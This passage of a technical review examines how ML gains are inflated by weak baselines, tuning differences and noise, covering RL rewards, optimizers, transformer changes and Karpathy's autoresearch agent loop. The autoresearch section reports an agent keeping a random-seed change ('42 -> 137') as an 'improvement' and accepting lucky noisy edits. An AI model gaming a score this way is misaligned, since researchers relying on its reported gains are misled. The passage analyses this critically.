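All these explanations assume a gain of 21.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official results and standardized evaluations of the same models, and found that most were far too low. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standardized evaluation gave 64.3% instead of 49.4%. Measured from 64.3%, the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 points to 14.2, and the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 to 6.5. The model trained with the format reward ends 1.1 points below this starting score.

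This correction is only an estimate. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not rerun the trained models, and a better evaluation might have raised the trained models' scores too. A fair comparison would test both models the same way, with the settings that suit each.

Small changes to the prompt can move the untrained model's score by as much as the disputed gains. Wu and colleagues raised the score by leaving out the official chat template, the fixed text that wraps each question, and found that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to this level. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), adding one worked example to the prompt raised accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4%, higher than Shao and colleagues reached with 300 steps of random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a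 follow-up to the original experiment, a prompt that had nothing to do with mathematics added 19.4 points. If training mainly teaches a model to cope with an unsuitable prompt, a better prompt achieves the same result with almost no computation.

The 64.3% comes from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), in which Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues re-evaluated many published models under the same conditions. They first tested nine models 20 times each with different random seeds. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition where each problem is worth 3.3 points. None of this variation comes from training, because the seed here changes only how a finished model samples its answers. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, could also move a score by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware could move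 it by up to 8.

Several published gains disappeared under these conditions. The Open-RS developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points from applying reinforcement learning to a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over ten seeds, Open-RS1 scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model it started from. Only one model in this group, DeepScaleR, improved robustly across the benchmarks.

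Reinforcement learning did better on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Three published methods raised the model's MATH-500 score from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%. These gains are roughly in line with the corrected gain of 14.2 points that Shao and colleagues got with correct rewards. On AIME 2025, a newer competition, the three methods scored between 7.8% and 10.7%, compared with 8.7% before training, and the differences are well within the noise.

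Even the program that grades the answers can change a result. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-14B beat the instruction-tuned version on MATH-500 by 10.8 points with one grader and by 0.8 points with another.

### What correct rewards add

Correct rewards still gave the largest gain on MATH-500 in Shao and colleagues' experiments. They also had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems postdate all the models, while the other rewards changed the score there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Only correct rewards clearly improved OLMo2-7B, and only correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on Wu and colleagues' new arithmetic problems.

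Correct rewards also seem to change the model in a different way from random ones. After 150 steps with the random reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code on 82% of the MATH-500 problems and scored 65.0%, about the same as the untrained model in the standardized evaluation. With correct rewards, it used code on only 47%, less than before training, and scored 78.2%. Its answers in plain words had become much more accurate. It would therefore be wrong to assume, from the rise in code use under random rewards, that correct rewards work the same way.

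It is less clear how many wrong labels training can tolerate. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most common mistakes. With up to 30% wrong labels, most models did nearly as well as with clean ones, but at 50% or more, Qwen got worse at graph problems and Llama got worse at mathematics and science. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared clean labels with heavily corrupted ones, including in a test where half the labels were wrong. Training on clean labels gave better results on all three benchmarks, and five newer algorithms did no better than GRPO on the same noisy data.

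## Language-model training gains re-measured under equal conditions

Low starting scores on MATH-500 inflated the gains from reinforcement learning. Comparisons of methods for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, have a similar weakness. The inventors of a new architecture or optimizer tune their own method carefully but often run the older one at settings chosen for another purpose. Several groups have repeated such comparisons, either tuning both methods equally or running all methods under the same conditions, and most of the reported gains shrank or disappeared. The remaining gains depended on the size of the model and on the other changes already in place.

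### Retuned LSTMs

The LSTM, a design from 1997, reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. By 2017 newer designs had overtaken it on standard tests. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM again with two of them: the recurrent highway network (RHN), which passes its memory through several processing steps per word, and NAS, which an automated search had picked out of thousands of candidates.

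Every model had the same budget of weights and the same automatic tuner. The tuner chose the learning rate, several dropout rates, the weight decay (which shrinks every weight slightly at each step) and the share of weights used to represent words. It used the results so far to predict which settings were worth trying next. Tuning one LSTM took about 1,500 trials, whereas a plain grid with five values for each of six settings would have 15,625 points.

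The table gives perplexity on test text, so lower is better. The published models had 24 to 28 million weights, and the retuned ones had 24 million.

| Design | Penn Treebank, published | Penn Treebank, retuned | WikiText-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

On Penn Treebank, tuning improved the LSTM by 10.7 points, the RHN by 3.2 and NAS by 4.3, which moved the LSTM from last place to first. The newer designs probably gained less because their inventors had already tuned them well.

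Melis and colleagues retrained the best models with new seeds and concluded that a gap of 1.0 is reliable. The LSTM's lead over NAS on Penn Treebank is only just larger than that, and the LSTM had an advantage there because the team tried it with one, two and four layers but tried each rival at a single depth. The one-layer LSTM scored 59.5, a tie with NAS. On WikiText-2, every LSTM of this size clearly beat both rivals. On a third dataset, which models read character by character, the largest LSTM and RHN tied. The evidence that the newer designs were no better than the LSTM is therefore stronger than the evidence that the LSTM was best.

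They also measured the effect of borrowing settings from another dataset. Earlier papers had run WikiText-2 with settings tuned on Penn Treebank. A one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 with those settings and 65.9 with settings tuned on WikiText-2. With the Penn Treebank settings, it would have looked slightly worse than the RHN.

### Transformer modifications in one codebase

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, investigated why so few proposed changes to the transformer had been widely adopted. They rebuilt dozens of them in one Google codebase, on a model with 223 million weights, and with few exceptions kept the optimizer and hyperparameters the same. Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve the model. Seed noise doesn't explain the differences they measured, since the baseline's loss had a standard deviation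 of only 0.005 over five short runs.

Some of the changes that helped were small, such as SwiGLU, an activation function that multiplies two transformed copies of its input. It lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789. Others added weights or computation, or came from people who had developed them in this same codebase. Narang and colleagues suspect that benefits often depend on details of the surrounding code, but their evidence is indirect because they tested only one codebase. The Switch Transformer, one of the successful changes developed in that codebase, also had five times as many weights as the baseline. To check their implementations, the researchers wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all six confirmed that the code was correct.

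Unlike Melis and colleagues, they deliberately did not retune. They argue that a useful change should work at ordinary settings, and that if bad settings explained the poor results, at least a few changes would have happened to suit those settings. This is only partly convincing, because the settings came from earlier work on a nearly standard transformer and so favour the baseline. They did try 25 other configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, but only 2 beat their first attempt. The better one lowered its loss after a short run from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182. The study is good evidence of what happens when someone adds a published change to a working system, but weaker evidence of how well the change could perform after tuning.

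*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) tested 19 variants, most of them newer, on models with 1.2 billion weights. It measured average accuracy on 12 tasks, where three seeds of the baseline had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Six changes beat the baseline by more than twice that. Two remained after a correction for the number of tests, but one of them diverged with all three seeds at 3 billion weights. The evidence for the other, a replacement for softmax in attention, is weaker than this result suggests, because comparing three seeds on each side gives p = 0.0053, above the corrected threshold of 0.0026.

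Zhao and colleagues conclude that most changes still do not transfer, but their results with larger models give some reason to doubt this. All seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion weights beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, and each gained more than it had at the smaller size. They trained the 3-billion-weight baseline only once, so one unlucky run could explain this pattern. Still, most of the changes were also trained with only one seed, and a test that weak will miss many real gains of half a point.

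In one comparison, replacing softmax with a sigmoid function raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut accuracy by 16 points, so studies that compare designs by loss alone may miss large differences in accuracy.

### Tuning the AdamW baseline

AdamW (Adam with a separate weight-decay step) is the usual optimizer for language models. Papers on proposed replacements mostly claim that AdamW needs 1.4 to 2 times as much training text to reach the same loss. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights.

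Many of the earlier papers had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3. On a model with 100 million weights, tuning only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore be twice as fast as AdamW with the copied settings without being better than AdamW with a tuned learning rate.

Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer in three phases:

1. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, tried every value on a grid, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until nothing helped. In one AdamW search, doubling the warm-up (the opening stretch in which the learning rate climbs) cut the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size cut it to 3.263. They did this in six settings that differed in model size or amount of text.
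2. They picked out the hyperparameters whose best values shift with model size or data, and retuned only those in six more settings. AdamW had four of them: learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size. Muon, one of the fastest new optimizers, had only the learning rate.
3. For each of these hyperparameters they fitted a formula, *h* = α*N*^(−*A*)*D*^(−*B*) + β, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the amount of text. The formula then supplied the settings for 1.2 billion weights. A full search for AdamW at that size found nothing more than 0.003 better.

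This is far more tuning than most optimizer papers report, but a search that changes one setting at a time can miss improvements that require changing two together. The check on the formula also covered only AdamW, so the larger Muon runs may have had worse settings than the AdamW runs.

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW, and the best speed-up fell from about 1.4 times at 0.1 billion weights to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. The fastest optimizers, such as Muon and Soap, treat each layer's weights as a matrix. Muon splits the update to a matrix into independent directions and gives them all about the same strength, while Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Among the 1.2-billion-weight models trained on the most text, Muon did not improve results on practical tasks, averaging 67.0% compared with 67.2% for AdamW.

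Using the same hyperparameters for every optimizer can make a comparison unfair, because the best values differ between optimizers. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer that steps by the sign of its averaged gradient, so fixing it at 0.1 for both gives Lion only a sixth of its best value. Doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value erased its lead over Mars, a variant of AdamW. Soap's inventors had tuned their AdamW baseline separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times came closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

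Even a tuned baseline can mislead if something else in the code is unusual. Sophia's inventors tuned AdamW's learning rate and claimed that Sophia was twice as fast. But their code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it is on well-shuffled text. In Wen and colleagues' setup, Sophia had no significant advantage on models with under half a billion weights.

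Comparing runs in the middle of training causes a different error. Most schedules lower the learning rate towards the end. Large steps keep the weights moving around a low region of the loss surface, and the loss falls quickly once the steps shrink. A checkpoint from halfway through a long run is therefore worse than the result of a complete run of half the length. How much worse depends on the optimizer and its settings, so two loss curves can cross several times before the end. For instance, some values of weight decay gave fast early progress and then a plateau.

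### Whether the speed-up survives at larger sizes

Wen and colleagues extrapolated from 16 runs that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspect that the shrinking speed-up came from poorly chosen settings on the larger models. They tuned each optimizer at 190 million weights and used rules to adjust the settings for larger models, up to 1.4 billion weights. They scaled the learning rate using μP, a theory of how to keep each layer's updates equally effective as layers get wider, and reduced weight decay in inverse proportion to width. With these settings, Muon, Soap and a related optimizer called Shampoo remained about 1.4 times faster than AdamW at every size.

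When they kept the learning rate and weight decay constant instead, Muon's advantage vanished quickly as models grew. Reducing both in proportion to width, a rule that works for AdamW, left Muon less than 1.1 times faster at 1.4 billion weights. Using another optimizer's scaling rule can therefore make a comparison as unfair as using its settings.

Small tuning errors matter this much because loss falls very slowly with compute. If loss *L* is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the compute, then

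d*C*/*C* = −(1/0.05) · d*L*/*L*

and a 2% difference in loss looks like a 40% difference in compute. By this formula, speed-ups of 1.1 and 1.4 times differ by only about 1.2% of the loss.

Qiu and colleagues checked that doubling or halving the learning rate or weight decay did not improve their larger models. But Wen and colleagues did not keep settings constant either; they fitted a separate formula for each optimizer. The two groups also used different batch sizes and amounts of text, so the disagreement about models of around a billion weights remains open. A third benchmark, by Semenov and colleagues, produced another ranking. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) reports that in this benchmark AdEMAMix and Mars, two relatives of AdamW, did particularly well on larger models, while Muon could lead in shorter runs. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the benchmark's smaller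 batches.

The largest test so far comes from NVIDIA. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compares Muon with AdamW on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. One model had 30 billion weights, 3 billion of them active at a time, and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. With equal batch sizes, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW, scored 2.9 points higher in mathematics and 0.5 higher in common-sense reasoning, and tied in coding. On a model with 72 billion weights, 8 billion of them active, Muon again reached a lower loss, but it scored 4.5 points higher in coding and 3.2 lower in mathematics. In that comparison, the Muon run also used twice the batch size and built up to it gradually, which the AdamW run did not do.

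Khona and colleagues did not tune the learning rate for each optimizer. Instead, they scaled Muon's updates to the same average size as AdamW's, a shortcut that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect as models get wider. Muon's lower loss is still evidence against the predicted reversal at 7 billion weights. However, the models and batch sizes (25 million tokens or more) were very different from those Wen and colleagues used to make the prediction.

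An optimizer that needs less training text may also fail to save time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on small models. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons. With equal training time, AdamW did better on language, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the running time. Limited tuning also hurt Muon more. With one randomly chosen setting, the expected shortfall was 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. Better code can reduce Muon's time overhead to under 10%, according to work that Wen and colleagues cite. But *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found the same conflict in much larger diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. In models with 1.3 to 15 billion weights, Muon had the lower loss after the same number of steps, but AdamW reached intermediate losses in less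 time.

Muon is now a baseline itself, and it can be just as badly tuned as earlier ones. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a proposed improvement to Muon's weight decay. On small models, about 90% of the gain disappeared once the ordinary version was tuned equally carefully. The remaining share rose from about 10% to 21% as the number of active weights increased eightfold, so testing only small models would have understated the real gain.

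### Compute-equivalent gain

Speed-ups measured by the amount of training text do not account for changes that make each training step use more compute. Compute-equivalent gain puts every change on one scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as the function *f*(*C*) for which the new method needs only *C*/*f*(*C*) of compute to match what the old method achieves with *C*. If *f*(*C*) is 4, the new method needs a quarter of the compute.

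An earlier analysis of published models had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain with experiments. They trained LSTMs and transformers with up to 29 million weights and fitted a curve to each, after subtracting 1.9 for the part of the loss that no model can remove:

LSTM: *L* − 1.9 = 39.7 *C*^(−0.067)

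Transformer: *L* − 1.9 = 86.2 *C*^(−0.093)

Setting the two losses equal gives an *f*(*C*) proportional to *C*^0.28, so the transformer's advantage almost doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The measured gain was 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. A transformer without four improvements made since 2017 had almost the same exponent as the modern one (0.089), so those improvements helped about as much at small sizes as at large ones.

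Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 2023 levels of compute and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training text contributed 3.7. Together these make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation covers a range of compute thousands of times larger than the experiments did. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even when the curves still match the losses measured at small scale. The experiments therefore support a growing advantage much more strongly than any particular figure for 2023.

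The LSTM baseline also needed retuning. Its settings came mostly from Melis and colleagues, who had trained on small datasets, where dropout helps. On a large sample of web text, removing dropout lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Keeping dropout would have exaggerated the transformer's advantage.

When a gain depends on scale, the choice of baseline can create a trend. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers of the same size stays constant at about 2 times.

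### Gains that do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues also took a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights and reverted one component at a time, trying at least three learning rates for each version. Normalizing before each block instead of after it gave a gain of 1.87 times, a newer way of encoding word positions gave one of 1.44, and SwiGLU gave one of 1.17. If the gains were independent, their product would equal the combined gain. For the four improvements made since 2017, the product is 3.55, but when all four were reverted together, the measured gain was only 1.33. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product is 21.7 and the measured gain is 7.9.

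The size of the shortfall depends on the method. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from fitted curves over many model sizes. Individual training runs, which seem to be the source of the single-component gains, give 2.7 for the four improvements together, which is still below 3.55 but much closer.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest an explanation by analogy with cars. A Ford Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the modern car's other parts were not designed to work with it. Someone who tested each modern part by swapping in its old equivalent would therefore overestimate each part's contribution.

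The table below uses invented scores to compare two patterns from earlier cases. In both, components X and Y together raise the score by 6 points, and seed noise is negligible. In the first pattern the components are redundant, like the 32-bit layer and the newer loss function that Khatri and colleagues tested. In the second the gain requires both, as with the normalization layer and the higher learning rate in case B.

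| | Redundant | Need each other |
|---|---|---|
| X alone | 5 | 1 |
| Y alone | 4 | 0 |
| X and Y together | 6 | 6 |
| Add-one effects of X and Y | 5 and 4 (sum 9) | 1 and 0 (sum 1) |
| Leave-one-out effects of X and Y | 2 and 1 (sum 3) | 6 and 5 (sum 11) |
| Shapley averages of X and Y | 3.5 and 2.5 (sum 6) | 3.5 and 2.5 (sum 6) |

Testing components by adding them one at a time gives effects that sum to more than the true gain when the components are redundant. Leave-one-out tests, which remove one component at a time, overstate the total when the components depend on each other. Gundlach and colleagues used leave-one-out tests and found separate gains that summed to more than the true gain, which is consistent with components that depend on each other.

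The two cases differ in their interaction, which is the gain from both components together minus the sum of the gains from each alone. The interaction is −3 for the redundant pair and +5 for the other pair. Compute-equivalent gains multiply when they are independent, so the subtraction uses their logarithms.

### Factorial designs and Shapley averages

Measuring interactions between components requires running several combinations of them. A full factorial design runs every combination, or 2ᵏ systems for *k* components. Engstrom and colleagues ran all 16 combinations of four of PPO's implementation details. Gundlach and colleagues reverted their four improvements only one at a time and all together, so we can't tell from their results which of the four interact. Training all 16 versions of their small model would have shown which ones do.

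A factorial design also needs fewer runs than a leave-one-out study to reach the same precision. With four components and one seed per combination, each component is present in eight runs and absent in eight, so all 16 contribute to the estimate of its average effect. A leave-one-out study has five systems and would need eight seeds of each, or 40 runs, to be as precise. However, the factorial average includes systems that nobody intends to use, while the leave-one-out effect is the effect of removing a component from the finished system.

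Shapley averaging, a method from game theory, divides the total gain among the components. A component's Shapley value is the average amount it improves the score when components are added to the baseline one at a time, taken over all possible orders. In the redundant case, X adds 5 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3.5. The values always sum to the total gain, which neither kind of ablation guarantees.

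Shapley values are less useful for deciding which components to keep. In the table, Y has a Shapley value of 2.5 in both cases, but removing it lowers the score by 1 point when the components are redundant and by 5 when they depend on each other. These averages should therefore appear next to the scores used to compute them.

An exact Shapley value requires the same 2ᵏ systems as a factorial design. Sampling some of the orders takes fewer runs. For ten components, 20 random orders take at most 182 runs with one seed each, compared with 1,024 for every combination. A simpler check runs the baseline, the complete system, and both the add-one and leave-one-out versions of each component, which takes 10 runs for four components and 22 for ten. If a component's two effects differ by more than the seed noise, it interacts with at least one other component, and a small factorial design on the components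 whose effects differ this much can show which ones interact.

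## Autoresearch: keeping every change that lowers the loss

Factorial designs need someone to plan the runs in advance. A simpler method is to have an agent work overnight, making one edit at a time, running the script once per edit and keeping each edit that improves the score. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released autoresearch, the best-known loop of this kind, in March 2026. It found improvements that carried over to a larger model, but it counted a change of random seed as an improvement too.

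### The loop

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) has three main files. One prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. Another holds the human's instructions in plain English. The agent edits only the third, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. This code is a simplified version of nanochat, Karpathy's code for training small language models.

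Each run trains for exactly five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). The script then measures bits per byte on validation text:

bits per byte = total loss on the text / (ln 2 × number of bytes in the text)

Dividing by bytes rather than tokens allows fair comparisons between models that split text differently. A model with a loss of 2.77 nats per token and an average of four bytes per token scores 1.00 bits per byte. A model with a loss of 3.40 nats and five bytes per token scores 0.98, which is slightly better despite the higher loss per token.

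If the score is lower than the best so far, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version. The loop completes about 12 runs an hour, or 100 in a night.

Because training time is limited, the score depends partly on how fast the model trains. BestHub's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights* describes a larger experiment in which going from 12 layers to 16 added 84% more weights but reduced the number of training steps by 23%, and the score got worse. A longer run might have favoured the bigger model. Scores also depend on the hardware. The unedited script scored 0.998 on an H100 processor in Gao, Fang and Zitnik's *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (2026) and about 0.991 on an H200 in Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues' *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026). That difference is larger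 than most single edits could produce.

### Seven hundred attempts

Karpathy left an agent running for two days on a 12-layer nanochat model. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. The helpful ones included changes to normalization, regularization, attention, Adam's β settings and the starting weights, according to the summary of Karpathy's post in Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026).

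Karpathy then applied all of these changes to a 24-layer model, and its "time to GPT-2" fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) defines this as the time eight H100s need to train a model that beats OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 on the CORE benchmark. Changing the training data had just cut it by more, from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

This is the best evidence that the loop works, because the model was larger, the training was longer and the agent had not been optimizing the CORE score. It supports the performance claim for the 20 changes as a group, but it can't show how much, if anything, each one contributed. The nanochat leaderboard also gives a single time and CORE score per entry, so the size of the noise in the 11% is unknown.

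Karpathy also published logs of shorter sessions on the five-minute script. One lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9773 in 89 experiments, and another from 0.9979 to 0.9697 in 126, according to *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*.

### Seed 137

The chart Karpathy posted with the first release, reproduced in Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, shows 83 experiments and 15 kept edits. A commenter in simonpure's Hacker News thread pointed out that the last kept edit is labeled "random seed 42 -> 137".

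Changing the random seed doesn't change the design, but the agent could edit the seed because it was in the training file, and it kept the edit because the score fell. The agent also kept an edit that added a warm-up over the first 5% of training. When Karpathy reported on the session that reached 0.9697, neither change had helped again. adlrocha's *Auto-research* quotes Karpathy as writing, "These things are fragile."

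The warm-up is more worrying than seed 137, which is obviously luck, because a warm-up has a respectable rationale: smaller steps at the start can prevent damage while the gradients are still erratic. In Ferreira and colleagues' version of the loop, the agent has to write one line with every edit saying what it changed and why, but that line doesn't affect whether the edit is accepted. Both edits were accepted on the same basis, a single lower score, and the rationale for the warm-up added no evidence.

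### The luckiest of a hundred useless edits

When someone picks the best of many noisy scores, that score is probably better than the design's true performance. This bias is called the selection effect, and its size is easy to calculate for a simple case.

Suppose the script's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.0007 bits per byte, and an agent tries 100 edits that make no difference at all. Each score is then the script's true average plus fresh noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the lowest of 100 scores falls about 2.5 standard deviations below the average:

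2.51 × 0.0007 ≈ 0.0018

So the luckiest useless edit looks 0.0018 better than the original. With 700 edits the figure rises only to about 0.0022.

The loop would keep more than one of these edits, because it accepts every new record. In a series of scores that differ only by chance, the second has a 1/2 chance of being the lowest so far, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on. Counting the original script as the first score, the expected number of kept edits is

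1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

This number doesn't depend on the size of the noise. Less noise makes the false gains smaller, but the loop accepts just as many.

Real improvements lead the agent to keep more useless edits, because each improvement replaces a lucky record with an ordinary score for the improved model, which is easier to beat by chance. Suppose five of the 100 edits, spread evenly through the session, bring large gains and the other 95 do nothing. The useless edits then fall into six stretches of about 16, and each stretch adds about 2.4 lucky records. The agent keeps about 20 edits, of which 15 are useless. Actual sessions should keep fewer useless edits, since many edits make the model clearly worse and have no chance of setting a record.

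The evidence for the total gain is much stronger than the evidence for the individual gains. The longer session improved the score by 0.0282, which is 40 times the assumed noise, or 20 times if the noise is twice as large. Luck also doesn't accumulate across edits, because each run has new noise. Only the luck in the final score inflates the total, probably by about 0.002. The final script can therefore be much better than the original even if most of the edits did nothing. Finding out which edits matter requires removing them again, as later agents did with their own stacked edits.

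These calculations assume that every edit changes the noise as much as a new seed would. That is too pessimistic for some edits, because the script normally kept the same seed. Prime Intellect, a company that had agents compete to speed up language-model training, found that the loss varies much less between reruns with the same seed than between seeds. It still varies somewhat because GPUs are not fully deterministic. Comparing two recipes with the same seed can therefore detect a smaller difference, but a small gain found this way may exist only with that seed. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured the noise themselves instead of relying on the estimate they were given, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results.

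In the experiment with 81 agents, one agent did nothing but run 100 different seeds, and many of the improvements that other agents had claimed were no larger than the spread across those seeds.

A lucky record can also block real improvements. Gao and colleagues built a system in which nine agents share results, and ran it for 50 experiments on Karpathy's script. They then started the ordinary single-agent loop from the best version, which had scored 0.9777. The loop made 100 attempts and kept none; the best scored 0.9783. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the agent repeatedly adjusting settings that were already close to their best values. But if 0.9777 were the script's true average, each harmless adjustment would have an even chance of beating it, and ten of them would almost certainly produce at least one lower score. So either nearly all 100 edits did harm, or 0.9777 was a lucky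 result that an equally good script would rarely match.

Their own system kept seven changes from the same starting point and reached 0.9730, an average gain of 0.0007 per change, which is as small as the noise assumed above. When a gain falls within the measured noise, the system retests it on a second seed. Yet one of the seven "improvements" was a recalibration of the starting score to allow for noise, which is not a design change.

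### Reusing one validation set

The choice of validation text is another source of luck, and extra seeds can't remove it. Every run in a session is scored on the same text, and some edits may suit that text better than language in general. Such an edit would lower the validation loss with ten seeds out of ten and still not help on new text. adlrocha raises this concern about running hundreds of experiments against one validation set. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their own work by calling the score a development measure, because their agents consulted it throughout the search.

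The effect may be small in autoresearch, since the model never trains on the validation text and the agent learns little more than one number from each run. In another experiment by Gao and colleagues, the average gain across a full benchmark was less than half the gain on the dataset used for development. Agents improved a method for predicting the effects of protein mutations, using a single dataset to judge their progress. On that dataset, the correlation between predicted and measured effects rose by 0.093, from 0.747 to 0.840. When the researchers froze the method and ran it on all 217 datasets in the benchmark, the average correlation rose by 0.043, from 0.657 to 0.700. Part of the difference may have come from the choice of dataset, because the researchers had picked one on which the old method did badly, leaving plenty of room for improvement.

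### Research or tuning

Some critics told Karpathy that autoresearch had reinvented part of AutoML, an older field that automates the choice of models and settings. Karpathy replied that neural architecture search, an AutoML method, was "totally useless by comparison", because autoresearch uses a language model that can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet.

A commenter in the Hacker News thread thought most of the kept edits looked like hyperparameter changes, and proposed comparing the agent with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past results to choose the next settings, over the same number of five-minute runs. Karpathy replied that the loop was different because it can rewrite the code, works step by step instead of running a wasteful grid, and needs no human. Only the ability to rewrite code clearly separates it from Bayesian optimization,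 which also learns from each result and runs unattended once someone has listed the settings. Karpathy agreed that many of the changes were tuning, and said the models seemed "cagy" and "scared" when a problem was too open-ended.

Ferreira and colleagues ran the comparison on 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's script, giving nine search methods 24 hours of GPU time each, with three seeds. TPE, a classical method, tries settings that are common among the good past trials and rare among the bad ones. CMA-ES, another classical method, draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution and keeps moving and reshaping it towards those that did well. Ferreira and colleagues also built a hybrid, Centaur, which shows a language model the current state of CMA-ES on 30% of trials and lets the model replace the settings that CMA-ES proposed. The table gives the lowest bits per byte that each method found,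 averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation. The original script scored about 0.991.

| Method | What it could change | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | The whole file | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | The whole file | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
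| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |

The agent limited to the 14 settings did worse than random search because it kept making small changes in one narrow region. Agents that could edit the whole file did much better. The agent with Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, tied with TPE, since it trailed by only 0.0002, far less than either method varied between runs. Ferreira and colleagues conclude instead that even this agent falls short of the best classical method.

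A tie still weakens the claim that the agent was doing research. Tuning 14 existing numbers gave an improvement of about 0.014, so the size of an equal gain by an agent isn't evidence of new ideas. Classical search serves as a control here, much as random rewards do for reinforcement learning. The comparison is imperfect because people chose the range of values for each setting, which gave the classical methods some human knowledge, and because the agents had no access to papers or other tools. Selection also makes every number in the table look better than it should, since each run's result is the lowest of roughly 300 or more noisy scores.

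Centaur's lead suggests that language models and classical search work well together. Ferreira and colleagues attribute the lead to Opus 4.6's better suggestions, since versions with weaker models scored about 0.9765. However, a version with a model of only 0.8 billion weights scored 0.9744 when the model controlled 10% of the trials. That score may also be partly luck, because it was the best result from five proportions, each tested with only two or three seeds. Still, it leaves open how much of the lead comes from the stronger model and how much from choosing the right proportion of trials for the model to control.

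Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, reaches the opposite conclusion from 10,469 experiments, though on a different task. For 27 days, two agents designed systems to detect collisions in dashcam videos. Li divided the variation in scores into a part between architectures and a part within them:

share explained by architecture = variation between architectures / total variation

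Architecture's share was 94%, and hyperparameters accounted for the other 6%. On a second collision dataset, architecture explained 75%. Li concludes that the agents were genuinely searching for architectures.

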